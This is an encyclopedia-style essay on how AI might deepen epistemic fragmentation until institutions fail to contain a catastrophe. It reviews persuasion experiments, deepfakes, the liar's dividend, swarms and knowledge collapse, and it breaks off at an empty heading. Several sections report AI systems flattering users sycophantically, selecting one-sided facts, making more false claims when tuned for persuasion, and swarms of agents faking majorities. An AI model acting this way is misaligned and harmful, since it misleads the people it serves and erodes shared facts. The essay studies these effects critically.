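# Epistemic fragmentation as a pathway to AI catastrophe

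## What the argument claims

Epistemic fragmentation occurs when groups or individuals see different information, trust different sources and lack a common basis for settling factual disputes. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that AI could cause or deepen this fragmentation until a society's institutions fail to prevent or contain a disaster. The argument is part of a wider concern about public epistemics, meaning how well a society forms accurate beliefs, corrects errors and settles factual disputes. Unlike the best-known accounts of AI catastrophe, it does not require a machine that escapes human control. Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher who answered questions in RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), said that the danger he had in mind required neither superintelligence nor sentience, only the worsening of effects that have already begun.

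### The four links

The argument is a chain, and each step depends on the one before it:

1. AI degrades shared beliefs.
2. Divided beliefs obstruct collective action and weaken institutions.
3. Weakened institutions handle dangers badly, including the dangers that come from AI.
4. One of those dangers, which a better-functioning society would have averted or contained, becomes a catastrophe.

Elizabeth Seger's *Exploring epistemic security* (2022) illustrates the middle of the chain with a scenario. A text message warns of a high risk of a nuclear strike on the nearest major city. The woman who receives it has read for months about tension between nuclear powers, so the warning is believable. But she also knows that many of the frightened accounts on social media are bots, and her first thought is that the message is fake. She has no way to check. If a few million people are in the same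 position, the emergency service can send out a warning, but people won't act on it.

In Seger's general account, people who receive conflicting information tend to reason their way to conflicting conclusions, which makes them hard to coordinate. When people stop trusting experts and authorities, the channels those authorities use to organise a response also break down. The damage can start before a crisis, because officials with unreliable information may miss an emerging threat or pursue a false one that an adversary has planted to distract them. All of this weakens institutional capacity, the ability of governments and other institutions to detect a problem, decide on a response and carry it out.

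Each link is a separate empirical claim. An experiment in which a chatbot changes people's opinions is evidence about only the first of the four. Causation can also run in the opposite direction. In *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*, Seger (2026) describes how British officials were slow to report the facts of an act of violence in Southport in 2024, and how invented stories about the attacker's identity spread in the absence of official information and contributed to riots. In that case, the institutional failure came before the false beliefs. Finding weak institutions and divided beliefs in the same country is therefore not enough to show which caused the other.

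### Where the idea came from

The middle links of the argument are older than the current worry about AI. In *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020) wrote about epistemic security, the protection of the processes by which a society produces, checks and spreads information. They ran workshops on hypothetical crises to find out how a democracy might lose the ability to decide in time and act together. They argued that modern information technology in general makes it easier for hostile or careless people to interfere with decisions, and spreads attention so thin that essential information may not reach those who need it. They also argued that it helps insular communities form and persist, and makes individual sources harder to judge.

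Two years later, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, linked the idea to AI and to the survival of civilisation. They listed eight "speculative hazards" that could contribute to existential risk, with "eroded epistemics" third, after weaponisation and enfeeblement. They suggested that disinformation campaigns tailored to each recipient and AI-written arguments persuasive enough to inflame crowds might together undermine collective decision-making, radicalise individuals, derail moral progress or "erode consensus reality". Their longer entry on the subject is four sentences long. It cites no experiment and does not explain how a confused public would lead to a permanent loss, which is the part of the argument that most needs explaining.

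### Fragmentation and its neighbours

People often confuse epistemic fragmentation with other conditions, such as ordinary disagreement about policy, in which people accept the same facts. For example, if a town laboratory finds lead in the tap water, every resident may accept the finding and still quarrel bitterly over whether to raise taxes for new pipes.

Suppose the laboratory's instrument is faulty. The water is full of lead, but the laboratory reports that it is clean, and everybody believes this. The residents share a false belief and may be poisoned as a result, but they are not fragmented, because one accurate test would correct them all at once. They would be fragmented if half the town trusted the laboratory, the other half trusted a video channel whose host calls the laboratory corrupt, and there were no further test that both halves would accept.

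That last condition matters most. People read different newspapers long before AI existed, but differing information does limited damage as long as readers accept the same laboratory, court or statistics office as the final authority.

Misinformation is false content in messages, while fragmentation is a property of a whole population and its sources, and either can exist without the other. Two groups that see accurate but entirely different selections of the news can end up with no shared basis for discussion, even if neither believes anything false. *Epistemic security*, a guide from the Global Forum for Media Development, makes a similar distinction between information integrity, which concerns the quality of content, and epistemic security, which concerns the stability of the system a society relies on for its knowledge.

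Polarisation is distance or hostility between groups, but two parties can loathe each other and still quote the same unemployment figures. Distrust also differs from fragmentation, since people who disbelieve their own government still share a common set of facts if they all turn to the same foreign broadcaster. These conditions surely reinforce one another, but a survey that finds rising dislike between parties has measured polarisation, and showing fragmentation would take further evidence. *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (Seger, 2023) similarly lists influence operations, the erosion of trust in expertise and extreme polarisation as distinct threats.

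The debate over AI's future is a current example of people lacking a common basis for settling disputes. Gilman (2026), in *The Epistemic Crisis Behind the AI Crazy*, observes that some people predict annual economic growth of 100% or more while others predict annihilation within a few years, and that society has no shared view of what would justify believing either. The observation is fair, but it is weak evidence of fragmentation. Predictions about the future can't be tested yet, so people who trusted all the same sources might disagree nearly as much.

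AI could also have the opposite effect, epistemic homogenisation, in which beliefs and sources converge and people come to share the same errors, as in the town with the faulty instrument. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes how AI agents could foster epistemic "monocultures" that favour certain ways of gathering information, framing problems and weighing evidence. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) lists belief homogenisation and belief reinforcement as separate threats. Fragmentation and homogenisation can happen at once if the members of each group grow more alike while the groups drift apart. Both count as degraded public epistemics, but they lead to different failures, because a homogenised society can act together and may act on a shared mistake.

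### Catastrophic and existential harm

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The difference is whether recovery is possible. A plague that killed most people would not be existential if the survivors rebuilt, but a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever remove might be existential even if far fewer people died.

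Writers differ widely on what counts as "catastrophic". Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use the word when a danger affects roughly 10% of the world's population, about 800 million people, and recovery remains possible. A survey of 272 AI experts by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland used a much lower threshold of more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harms (GlobeNewswire, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI*, 2026). Hurricane Katrina exceeded the financial threshold. A probability the experts gave for a catastrophe in their sense is therefore weak evidence about the probability of one in Grey and Segerie's sense, and weaker evidence about extinction.

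The phrase "comparable harms" also matters. *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a forum post that introduces the same survey, gives the third criterion as "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". Under that wording, severe damage to public epistemics could qualify as a catastrophe even if nobody died and no money was lost. Grey and Segerie's examples of catastrophes also include democratic institutions failing amid AI-powered disinformation and a fractured sense of shared reality, but they add that recovery from harms of this class is generally possible. Anyone who argues that the four-link chain extends to existential catastrophe therefore has to explain why the damage would be permanent.

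### Three roles in a catastrophe

Even with the thresholds fixed, degraded public epistemics could be a direct cause of a catastrophe, a risk factor for one, or part of the catastrophe itself.

A direct cause sets off the disaster without any outside danger. Seger's small-scale example is the panic at Oxford Circus in London in 2017, when two men shouted at each other on an underground platform, false reports of gunshots spread on Twitter, and the crowd stampeded. Her larger example is a hypothetical bank run that experts worked through at a workshop in September 2025. In the scenario, hostile states wear down confidence in British banks over time, fabricated videos of trusted financial figures circulate, and customers withdraw money faster than the digital systems can handle. In 2019, false rumours on WhatsApp did lead customers of Metro Bank to pull out their money while the bank was solvent.

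Neither of the real events was anywhere near catastrophic, and both are better examples of misinformation than of fragmentation. A bank run happens because many people believe the same thing at the same time. Fragmentation matters later, when the central bank issues a true denial and only some depositors are willing to believe it.

The second role is that of a risk factor, a term taken from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). A risk factor raises the probability of catastrophe from other causes without being a catastrophe itself. High blood pressure works this way in medicine, since it usually kills by making a stroke or heart attack more likely.

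Hendrycks and Mazeika offer a formula that helps to place the idea:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to Cope

Hendrycks and Mazeika intend the risk formula as notional, and its multiplication signs mean only that the terms interact. If the hazard is a new virus, a population that cannot agree whether the virus is real is more vulnerable to it, and a government copes less well if few people believe what it says. Fragmentation would then act mainly on vulnerability and the ability to cope, even though Hendrycks and Mazeika list eroded epistemics as a hazard.

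Seger has made the risk-factor case most persistently. In The Star's *The greatest security threat of the post-truth age* (2022), she warned that people might know exactly how to save the world and still fail because of a degraded information environment. In her 2023 paper she argues, more surprisingly, that epistemic security deserves priority among global catastrophic risks (the "GCR" of her title) because the level a society needs is rising, given the risks and crises it must prepare for, and not because its present state is especially dire or threats to it will get much worse. If she is right, a public no more divided than today's could fall short because the dangers became harder to manage. This version of the argument doesn't need the first link, so showing that AI leaves public beliefs roughly as they are would not be enough to answer her.

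In the third role, the epistemic damage is part of what makes the outcome a catastrophe. Boudreaux comes close to this when he compares AI to climate change, a "slow-moving catastrophe" that diminishes the institutions and the agency people need to live meaningful lives. *A sketch of AI-driven epistemic lock-in*, a forum post, goes much further. In its scenario, people defer more and more to AI systems, coalitions form behind different reasoning agents and hand over their resources to them, and the agents trade with one another. How each coalition's share of the future is used then depends on which agent it backed. People lose the practical ability to discover that their agent was wrong, even if nobody dies. The scenario is speculative, and its author offers it as a sketch.

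Whether slow damage can be an existential catastrophe depends partly on how the term is defined. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes Ord as defining catastrophe as "a single decisive event", which excludes harm that builds up over a series of events. She proposes a second type, accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms add up and interact until a shock causes irreversible collapse. She includes networks of social trust among the systems that AI could weaken along the way. In her account, epistemic damage is both one of the accumulating harms and a reason why society cannot absorb the final shock.

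The roles are easier to tell apart in a thought experiment than by their definitions. In a world with no pandemics, nuclear weapons or dangerous AI, a pure risk factor would cause no catastrophe, because there would be no threat for it to make worse. A direct cause could still produce one through panic. And if the permanent loss of a society's ability to correct its errors is itself a catastrophe, it would be one even in that world.

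The most prominent recent statement of the concern leans towards the risk-factor reading. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, June 2026), whose 30 authors include Seger and Kasirzadeh, identifies three mechanisms by which AI could cause systemic epistemic decline. It concludes that humanity's ability to handle both AI and non-AI risks "may depend" on how epistemically resilient its institutions are. This is an argument about risk, not a prediction. Yang and colleagues also think AI could be an unprecedented means of improving public epistemics, although they do not expect that to happen by default. They are more confident about homogenisation than about fragmentation, writing that feedback loops between people and AI systems already drive homogenisation and may lead to fragmentation.

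## How AI changes what the public believes

The first step in the argument is that AI degrades shared beliefs. Researchers have most thoroughly tested the simplest part of this claim, which is that a chatbot can change people's political opinions by talking to them.

### Persuasion by conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants in the treatment group discussed a political issue with one of 19 large language models, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers told the model which side to argue. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The gap in average agreement between the two groups afterwards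 was 9.4 points in the average condition. The same average could come from everybody moving a little or from a few people moving a long way, so it doesn't show how many people changed sides.

The researchers varied the models, their training and their instructions to see what made them more persuasive. Bigger models were more persuasive, but a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them added only about 1.6 points. Adjustments made after this training had a larger effect: two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points. In another test, a second model scored at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and the chatbot sent the one with the highest score. This raised a small open-source model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model. Many small models can run on a laptop, so a few large companies are unlikely to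 remain the only ones with persuasive AI.

The most effective instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence, which produced an effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for "Be as persuasive as you can". Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive, and so did deep canvassing, a technique of sympathetic listening that campaigners use on doorsteps. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added only 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than 1 point. This is a problem for Hendrycks and Mazeika's account of eroded epistemics, which relies partly on disinformation tailored to each recipient.

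The effect on accuracy is more worrying. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI fact-checker, validated against professional human fact-checkers, to check 466,769 of the models' claims, and rated 81% of them accurate. But the most persuasive settings tended to produce more false claims. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive features would have a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people, though, because a model told to fabricate information made more of them and was no more persuasive. Perhaps accuracy falls because a model told to produce more and more facts runs out of accurate claims to make.

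Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared the persuasiveness of AI with that of 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The participants they argued with were not told whether their partner was a person or a machine.

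| Persuader | Effect on agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (average of the first two studies) | 13.9 |

For coaching, the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them, where they could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

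Speed explains most of the gap. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also almost unable to detect inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had practically no correlation (r = 0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied.

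This matters more for public knowledge than the defeat of the debaters. If listeners cannot filter out false claims, how accurate their beliefs become depends on whoever built and instructed the model. AI persuasion could still leave the public better informed, since some models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate. Ordinary political advocacy is often selective or misleading too, so the effect depends on what AI persuasion replaces.

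### From a paid conversation to an electorate

AI's persuasive effects fade over time. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. For the 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered the questions about political issues again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment on behaviour, AI had been more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

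So one conversation has a small lasting effect on what a person believes. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would keep reinforcing that effect, which is the question that matters for people who talk to a chatbot every day.

An electorate also differs from a sample of paid volunteers. The median political conversation in the 2026 experiments lasted 14 minutes, and few voters will give a campaign's chatbot that much attention. If one voter in fifty did, and those voters responded as the participants did, average agreement across the electorate would be about a quarter of a point higher immediately afterwards and about 0.04 points higher at the time of the follow-up. A margin of less than a quarter of a point could decide a very close contest, but greater agreement with a policy doesn't necessarily change a vote, and the opposing campaign has chatbots too.

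Opinions of well-known candidates may also be harder to move than opinions on policy. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment published in *Nature* with more than 2,000 participants. After about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards her.

These findings show that AI can persuade people, but they are not yet evidence of fragmentation. In the 2025 experiments, people who initially disagreed with the AI's position moved further than the average participant, so an AI that argued the same case to everybody would bring opinions closer together. Persuasion divides a population only if different groups hear opposing cases, as they would if each party's chatbot spoke mainly to that party's supporters. The effect of AI persuasion on a society therefore depends on who uses it and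 whom they target.

### Fakes, false crowds and the liar's dividend

Fabrication corrupts the evidence that people argue from. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) describes fabrication as a stack of layers. The bottom layer is synthetic content, such as a video of an event that never happened. The next is synthetic identity, such as a cloned voice or a social media account with a plausible history, which supplies an apparent witness. The third is synthetic interaction, in which the witness answers questions. Courts, newsrooms, banks and election officials are at the top, and many of their procedures rely on a familiar voice or an official-looking document being hard to forge.

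Ferrara's clearest example is a fraud that Hong Kong police described in early 2024. An employee joined a video meeting with what appeared to be senior colleagues and then authorised large transfers of money. The fraudsters had fabricated the colleagues from public video and audio. The case shows that a fake can fool someone who has a reason to attend a meeting. It provides much less evidence about whether fakes change what millions of people believe, since the public has no particular reason to watch any given video.

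AI can contribute to fragmentation through what Ferrara calls micro-segmentation. A propagandist who can write a thousand versions of a story at no cost can send a different one to each small group. Fact-checkers then have no single false claim to correct, and a correction may never reach the people who saw the version it refutes. In principle, each group ends up with apparently credible evidence for its own account of events.

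*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science*, defines a swarm as a set of AI agents that keep persistent identities, remember earlier exchanges, coordinate with one another and adjust their tactics to people's responses, with little human supervision. Older bot networks repeat the same message, so they are fairly easy to spot. A swarm could join a community, talk like its members and create the impression that most of them already hold some view. People take cues from what others around them seem to think, so a false majority might shift opinion even if no single message persuades anyone. The article also describes how swarms could show different communities different versions of reality, and seed the web with text for later AI models to learn from.

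This is a forecast. Its components exist, but the article reports no swarm that has changed a population's beliefs and doesn't estimate how likely that is. The weakest step is probably gaining an audience, because the agents need accounts that platforms don't remove and communities that want to listen to newcomers. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note, about AI persuasion in general, that verification systems still control access to many of the places where people talk.

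Fakes can also do damage without fooling anyone. Once people know that convincing forgeries exist, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a crowd greeting Harris at Detroit's airport was an AI fabrication, although reporters and thousands of supporters had been there.

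The liar's dividend is the effect of fabrication closest to fragmentation in the strict sense, because recordings have been among the better tests that both sides of a dispute would accept. In the town with the contaminated water, a video of the laboratory's director taking a bribe would once have settled much of the dispute. Now his supporters can call it fake, and his critics can say the same of any recording that clears him. Ferrara describes two ways a society can fail here: credulity, when people believe convincing fabrications, and cynicism, when they believe nothing, including true evidence.

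Experiments only partly support the worry that politicians can escape real scandals by calling them fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments in which more than 15,000 American adults learned about a politician's real scandal and then read his response. Politicians who falsely dismissed the story as misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent, but this had little effect when people saw the scandal on video rather than reading about it. The data predate the current generation of AI video tools, however, and the public's confidence in video may have fallen since then, in which case false denials should now be more effective.

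### Supply, demand and elections

Sceptics doubt that more fakes will mean more false belief. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation Reloaded?*, argued that the internet already holds far more misinformation than anybody could read, and that most people see very little of it. A small minority consumes most of it, usually because it fits what they already think or because they distrust mainstream sources. On this view, demand limits the effect of misinformation, so increasing the supply changes little. Better fakes would not change much either, because people who want to believe a claim already accept evidence as crude as an old photograph with a false caption. Simon, Altay and Mercier also doubted that personalised messages would persuade much better than ordinary ones, and the small effect of personalisation in the 2025 experiments supports them.

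Evidence from the 2024 elections favoured the sceptics. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms around that year's major elections. Meta was reporting on its own platforms, but independent researchers reached similar conclusions. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that about half of the items in a public database had no deceptive purpose, and that the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute counted 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections of 2024. They found no good evidence that AI had changed a result, but warned that data on how such content affects voters was scarce.

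Expert opinion differs sharply from these findings. *The Verification Crisis* (2026) surveyed experts on AI-generated disinformation, and 90.5% placed election interference among the three most urgent risks. Some worried less about any particular lie than about people no longer believing that truth is possible. One AI researcher said that epistemic fragmentation "is more dangerous than any single fake video". That may be right, but neither a count of fake videos nor an opinion survey would detect that danger.

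The election studies also count only public items that somebody noticed, so they miss private conversations. They can miss a collapse in the losing side's confidence in the count, which can happen even when the rightful candidate wins. And they describe an earlier stage of the technology. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations have begun using AI to chat with voters by text. The American midterms on 3 November 2026 will be among the first national contests in which this happens at any scale, so its effects there can't be studied yet. The evidence so far supports the claim that fabricated content had little visible effect on the 2024 elections, but not the stronger claim that AI cannot affect elections.

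The argument from demand also has a limit that was hard to see in 2023. It applies only to content that must find an audience, and chatbots already have one. Hundreds of millions of people choose to consult them every week, some about politics.

### Assistants that agree with everyone

The danger from an AI assistant is that it may tell people what they already think. Chatbots' tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy. Developers refine their models using people's ratings, and people tend to like answers that agree with them, so the models learn to agree. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found sycophancy in five leading assistants, and found that human raters sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

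This can easily lead to fragmentation. Two neighbours who disagree about a vaccine might each ask an assistant about it, in words that reveal their views. Each gets a fluent answer that leans toward their own view. Both become more confident and believe they have checked with a neutral source. If the assistant remembers earlier conversations, it has more information about each person's views the next time they ask.

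Experiments support several of these steps. *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,285 people who discussed political topics with chatbots. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbot and thought it was unbiased, but considered the one that disagreed highly biased. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) found that people who searched for information through a conversational AI system asked more one-sided questions than people who used ordinary web search. This effect was stronger when the AI took the user's side.

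Demand for misinformation comes mostly from a small minority, but if most people enjoy agreement and mistake it for neutrality, demand for a sycophantic assistant is close to universal. A company that makes its product less agreeable may then lose customers. In theory, this answers the sceptics' objection fairly well. However, these experiments are as short as the persuasion experiments, and an effect measured after a few minutes may not keep growing for years. Chatbots can also reduce belief in conspiracy theories when instructed to argue against them, so reinforcing users' beliefs is a result of how developers design assistants, and they could design it out.

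In *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026) suggest that conversations between one person and one AI could fragment society beyond the level of communities, into "innumerable dyadic bubbles", each with its own standards for deciding which testimony about the world to trust. In one respect this would be worse than ordinary echo chambers, whose members at least share their errors and can organise around them. As an early warning, Pollak and colleagues point to clinical reports of people who developed delusions after chatbots endorsed and elaborated their false beliefs. They regard these cases as the visible extreme of something milder and more widespread. This is still a hypothesis, because rare clinical cases can reveal a mechanism but cannot show how common its mild form is.

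A chatbot that praises every user's reasoning is irritating, but users still share the same facts if it gives them all the same unemployment figure. It does damage when it changes the figure to suit the user, or selects only the true facts that suit them. Rathje and colleagues found that users' views became more extreme and certain largely because of one-sided facts, while flattery caused their enjoyment. Selective use of facts is hard to catch because every sentence in each user's answer may pass a fact-check.

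### When AI output becomes the source

AI assistants draw on what people write, and people increasingly write with assistants. Someone asks a chatbot a question and uses the answer in an article or post, which other people read and repeat. Developers then collect this writing from the web and train the next model on it. Each time the cycle repeats, common ideas are more likely to survive than rare ones. AI-written text already appears in the news, and *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of published US news articles.

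A technical version of the loop is well established. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed that generative models trained repeatedly on their own output degenerate, losing the rarest parts of the original data first. The loop is harder to study in human societies. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes how Qiu and colleagues looked for a loss of diversity in records of people's use of GPT models. They found "sudden but sustained drops in diversity after the release of new GPT iterations", which is consistent with the loop. But diversity rose in some periods, and Qiu and colleagues claimed only partial support for the idea.

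*AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a feedback loop in which AI systems retrain on what circulates among people, and people pass on what AI systems produce. If the coupling between the two is strong enough, distortions grow with each round until the information in the system is worthless. Nobody has shown that the coupling in real societies is that strong. In the model, errors that start at the most connected points do disproportionate damage, which is a reason to worry about search engines and recommendation systems in particular.

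Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) reach a related conclusion, knowledge collapse, from economic incentives. Their model, which Kallel and El Louadi (2026) reconstruct in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, distinguishes general knowledge, such as the principles of pathology, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. Each is of little use without the other. A doctor who works through a hard diagnosis helps the patient and also adds a little to what the profession knows. AI supplies the diagnosis without adding to that shared knowledge. Doctors then make less effort, general knowledge decays, and eventually the AI's answers, which depend on it, get worse too. In Kallel and El Louadi's simplified version, next year's stock of general knowledge is G′ = (1 − δ)G + λe, where G is this year's stock, δ is the fraction that decays, e is average human effort and λ is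 how much each unit of effort adds. More accurate AI reduces e. Past a certain accuracy, the loss can outweigh the benefit of better answers, and the stock can fall to a permanently low level. This result depends on general and particular knowledge being strong complements, on AI producing no general knowledge and, above all, on people cutting their effort sharply as AI improves. The collapse doesn't happen if professional standards or curiosity keep them working. The original paper does not estimate how sharply effort falls.

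The best evidence for the model's mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi report that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable sites and to regions with restricted access. Programmers presumably still have problems but now solve more of them in private. That could mean less shared knowledge, or the same reasoning could have moved to places where researchers can't see it. Shared knowledge might even grow if programmers spend the time they save on harder problems and publish the results.

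Thousands of people can read, dispute and correct a public answer on Stack Overflow. When each of them gets a private answer from an AI instead, nobody else sees the mistakes, and two people may never find out that their answers differ. The economic model leaves out this link to fragmentation.

### Convergence or division

These mechanisms do not all push in the same direction. Yang and colleagues describe three, which are persuasion and manipulation, people handing over their thinking to machines, and feedback loops. In their account, homogenisation comes first and fragmentation may follow. If they are right, the fragmentation that the four-link argument begins with is still mostly a prediction, and what is happening now is closer to homogenisation.

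The evidence for convergence is the more direct of the two. Besides the usage records, *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) cites controlled studies in which AI raised the quality or novelty of each person's work but made the group's work less varied. The structure of the industry also points to convergence. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) notes that most users rely on a few systems, chiefly ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, so an update to one of them could move many people's beliefs in the same direction.

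But most of these studies measure the variety of what people ask or write, which is a poor guide to whether they believe each other. Political enemies can use the same phrases and essay structure and still reject each other's evidence. Some loss of variety is also deliberate and welcome. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) points out that developers try to make their models' answers more accurate and less abusive, which rules out many possible answers. For example, public epistemics improve if everyone stops hearing that a bogus cure works, even though the range of available opinion narrows.

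The argument that AI divides the public rests on the sycophancy experiments, the liar's dividend and the low cost of targeted fakes. There is good evidence about individuals but almost none about populations. The argument's advantage is that growing certainty in opposing views and the ability to dismiss genuine recordings both directly affect whether people can settle a dispute.

The two processes are compatible if they affect different things. *Narrowing the Horizon* suggests that AI systems may reduce the range of perspectives people encounter, and that personalisation may produce even narrower echo chambers. A society could then discuss fewer subjects in more uniform language while agreeing less about the facts of each one. The choice of subjects also matters politically, because people tend to treat the issues they hear most about as the important ones.

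AI's effect on political division depends heavily on whether people use the same chatbots. Social media users already ask chatbots to settle political arguments. If both sides accept the answer, the chatbot serves as a shared source of facts, but its errors can mislead both sides at once. If conservatives and progressives come to use different chatbots, each trained to suit its customers, the same habit would deepen the division, because each side would have its own authority to cite. The companies that build these systems have a large influence on which outcome occurs, since they decide which positions their models will argue for.

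Current experiments cannot show whether AI is fragmenting public beliefs, because they mostly measure whether a person's opinion changed. To detect fragmentation, researchers would need to follow people with opposing views through months of ordinary AI use and test whether they still accept the same evidence when it contradicts their views.

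## How divided beliefs obstruct collective action

Divided beliefs can stop people from acting together, but not every division does. Neighbours will put out a fire while disagreeing about how it started. Division can obstruct action in two ways that are easy to confuse. People who agree about a danger may fail to act because they lack common knowledge of it. People who reject a warning can also use a blocking vote to stop those who accept it.

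### Missing common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Common knowledge matters whenever an action is worth taking only if other people join in.

Suppose, as an illustration with invented numbers, that two farmers own neighbouring stretches of a riverbank and expect a flood. If both raise their banks, each gains 1. If only one does, the water comes in through the other's land, and the lone builder loses 3 in wasted work. Doing nothing scores 0. If p is a farmer's confidence that her neighbour will build, then building is worth, on average,

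1 × p − 3 × (1 − p) = 4p − 3

which is above zero only if p is more than 75%. Now suppose each farmer is 90% sure that the flood is coming but only 70% sure that the other will build. Building is worth −0.2 to each of them, so both stay at home.

This calculation does not use the 90% figure, so even if both farmers became certain of the flood, they would not build unless they also became more confident in each other. A siren therefore does more than a private text message with the same warning, because everyone who hears it knows that the neighbours heard it too. Fragmentation removes this shared knowledge, because a farmer who hears the forecast learns little about what her neighbour will do if he may be following a channel that calls flood warnings a hoax. He may in fact believe the forecast and be staying at home only because he doubts her.

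The problem gets worse as more people have to take part. If the flood defence depends on six other farmers, and a farmer is 95% sure that each one will build, independently of the others, she is only about 74% sure that all six will, which is just below the threshold.

But the threshold depends on the stakes, which a government can change. If the county promises to repay 2 of the 3 that a lone builder would lose, building becomes worthwhile at any confidence above 50%, and the two original farmers both build. Deposit insurance does something similar for banks, where an uninsured deposit is safe only if other depositors leave their money in. Money and law can replace much of the need for shared belief, provided people believe the promise.

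Many protective measures also depend much less on what other people do. A vaccine protects the person who takes it even if nobody else does, so doubting that others will take it is a poor reason to refuse it. A lack of common knowledge matters most when acting alone achieves nothing.

### The blocking vote

The next example, also with invented numbers, compares two societies that receive the same warning. Each society has two equal-sized groups, and 65% of its people accept the warning.

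| | Acceptance in group A | Acceptance in group B | Overall acceptance | Majority in both groups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even society | 65% | 65% | 65% | Yes |
| Split society | 95% | 35% | 65% | No |

If a response needs a majority in both groups, only the even society can act. A national opinion poll would not show this difference between the two societies. The split society could convince everyone in group A and just under half of group B, raising overall acceptance to almost 75%, and still be unable to respond, while the even society could respond with just over 50%.

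Solving this problem requires persuading roughly another 15% of group B, and in a fragmented society those people don't trust group A's sources. Publicizing everybody's beliefs doesn't help, because people may already know them. Making group A more certain doesn't help either.

The result also depends on the voting rule. Under a simple national majority, both societies act. Division therefore does the most harm when a decision needs the consent of several bodies, such as two legislative chambers controlled by different parties, or the states of a federation. A group can also have an informal veto if the response needs its cooperation and nobody can compel it.

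Both examples show only that division could obstruct action, but the experts who worked through crisis scenarios in September 2025 concluded that it would. In one scenario, deepfakes and coordinated disinformation blame a minority community for a far-right chemical attack, and retaliatory violence breaks out. Seger reports that division and distrust make such crises increasingly hard to respond to, but this is expert judgement about invented events. The COVID-19 pandemic is a real case with far more data.

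### Trust and infections across countries

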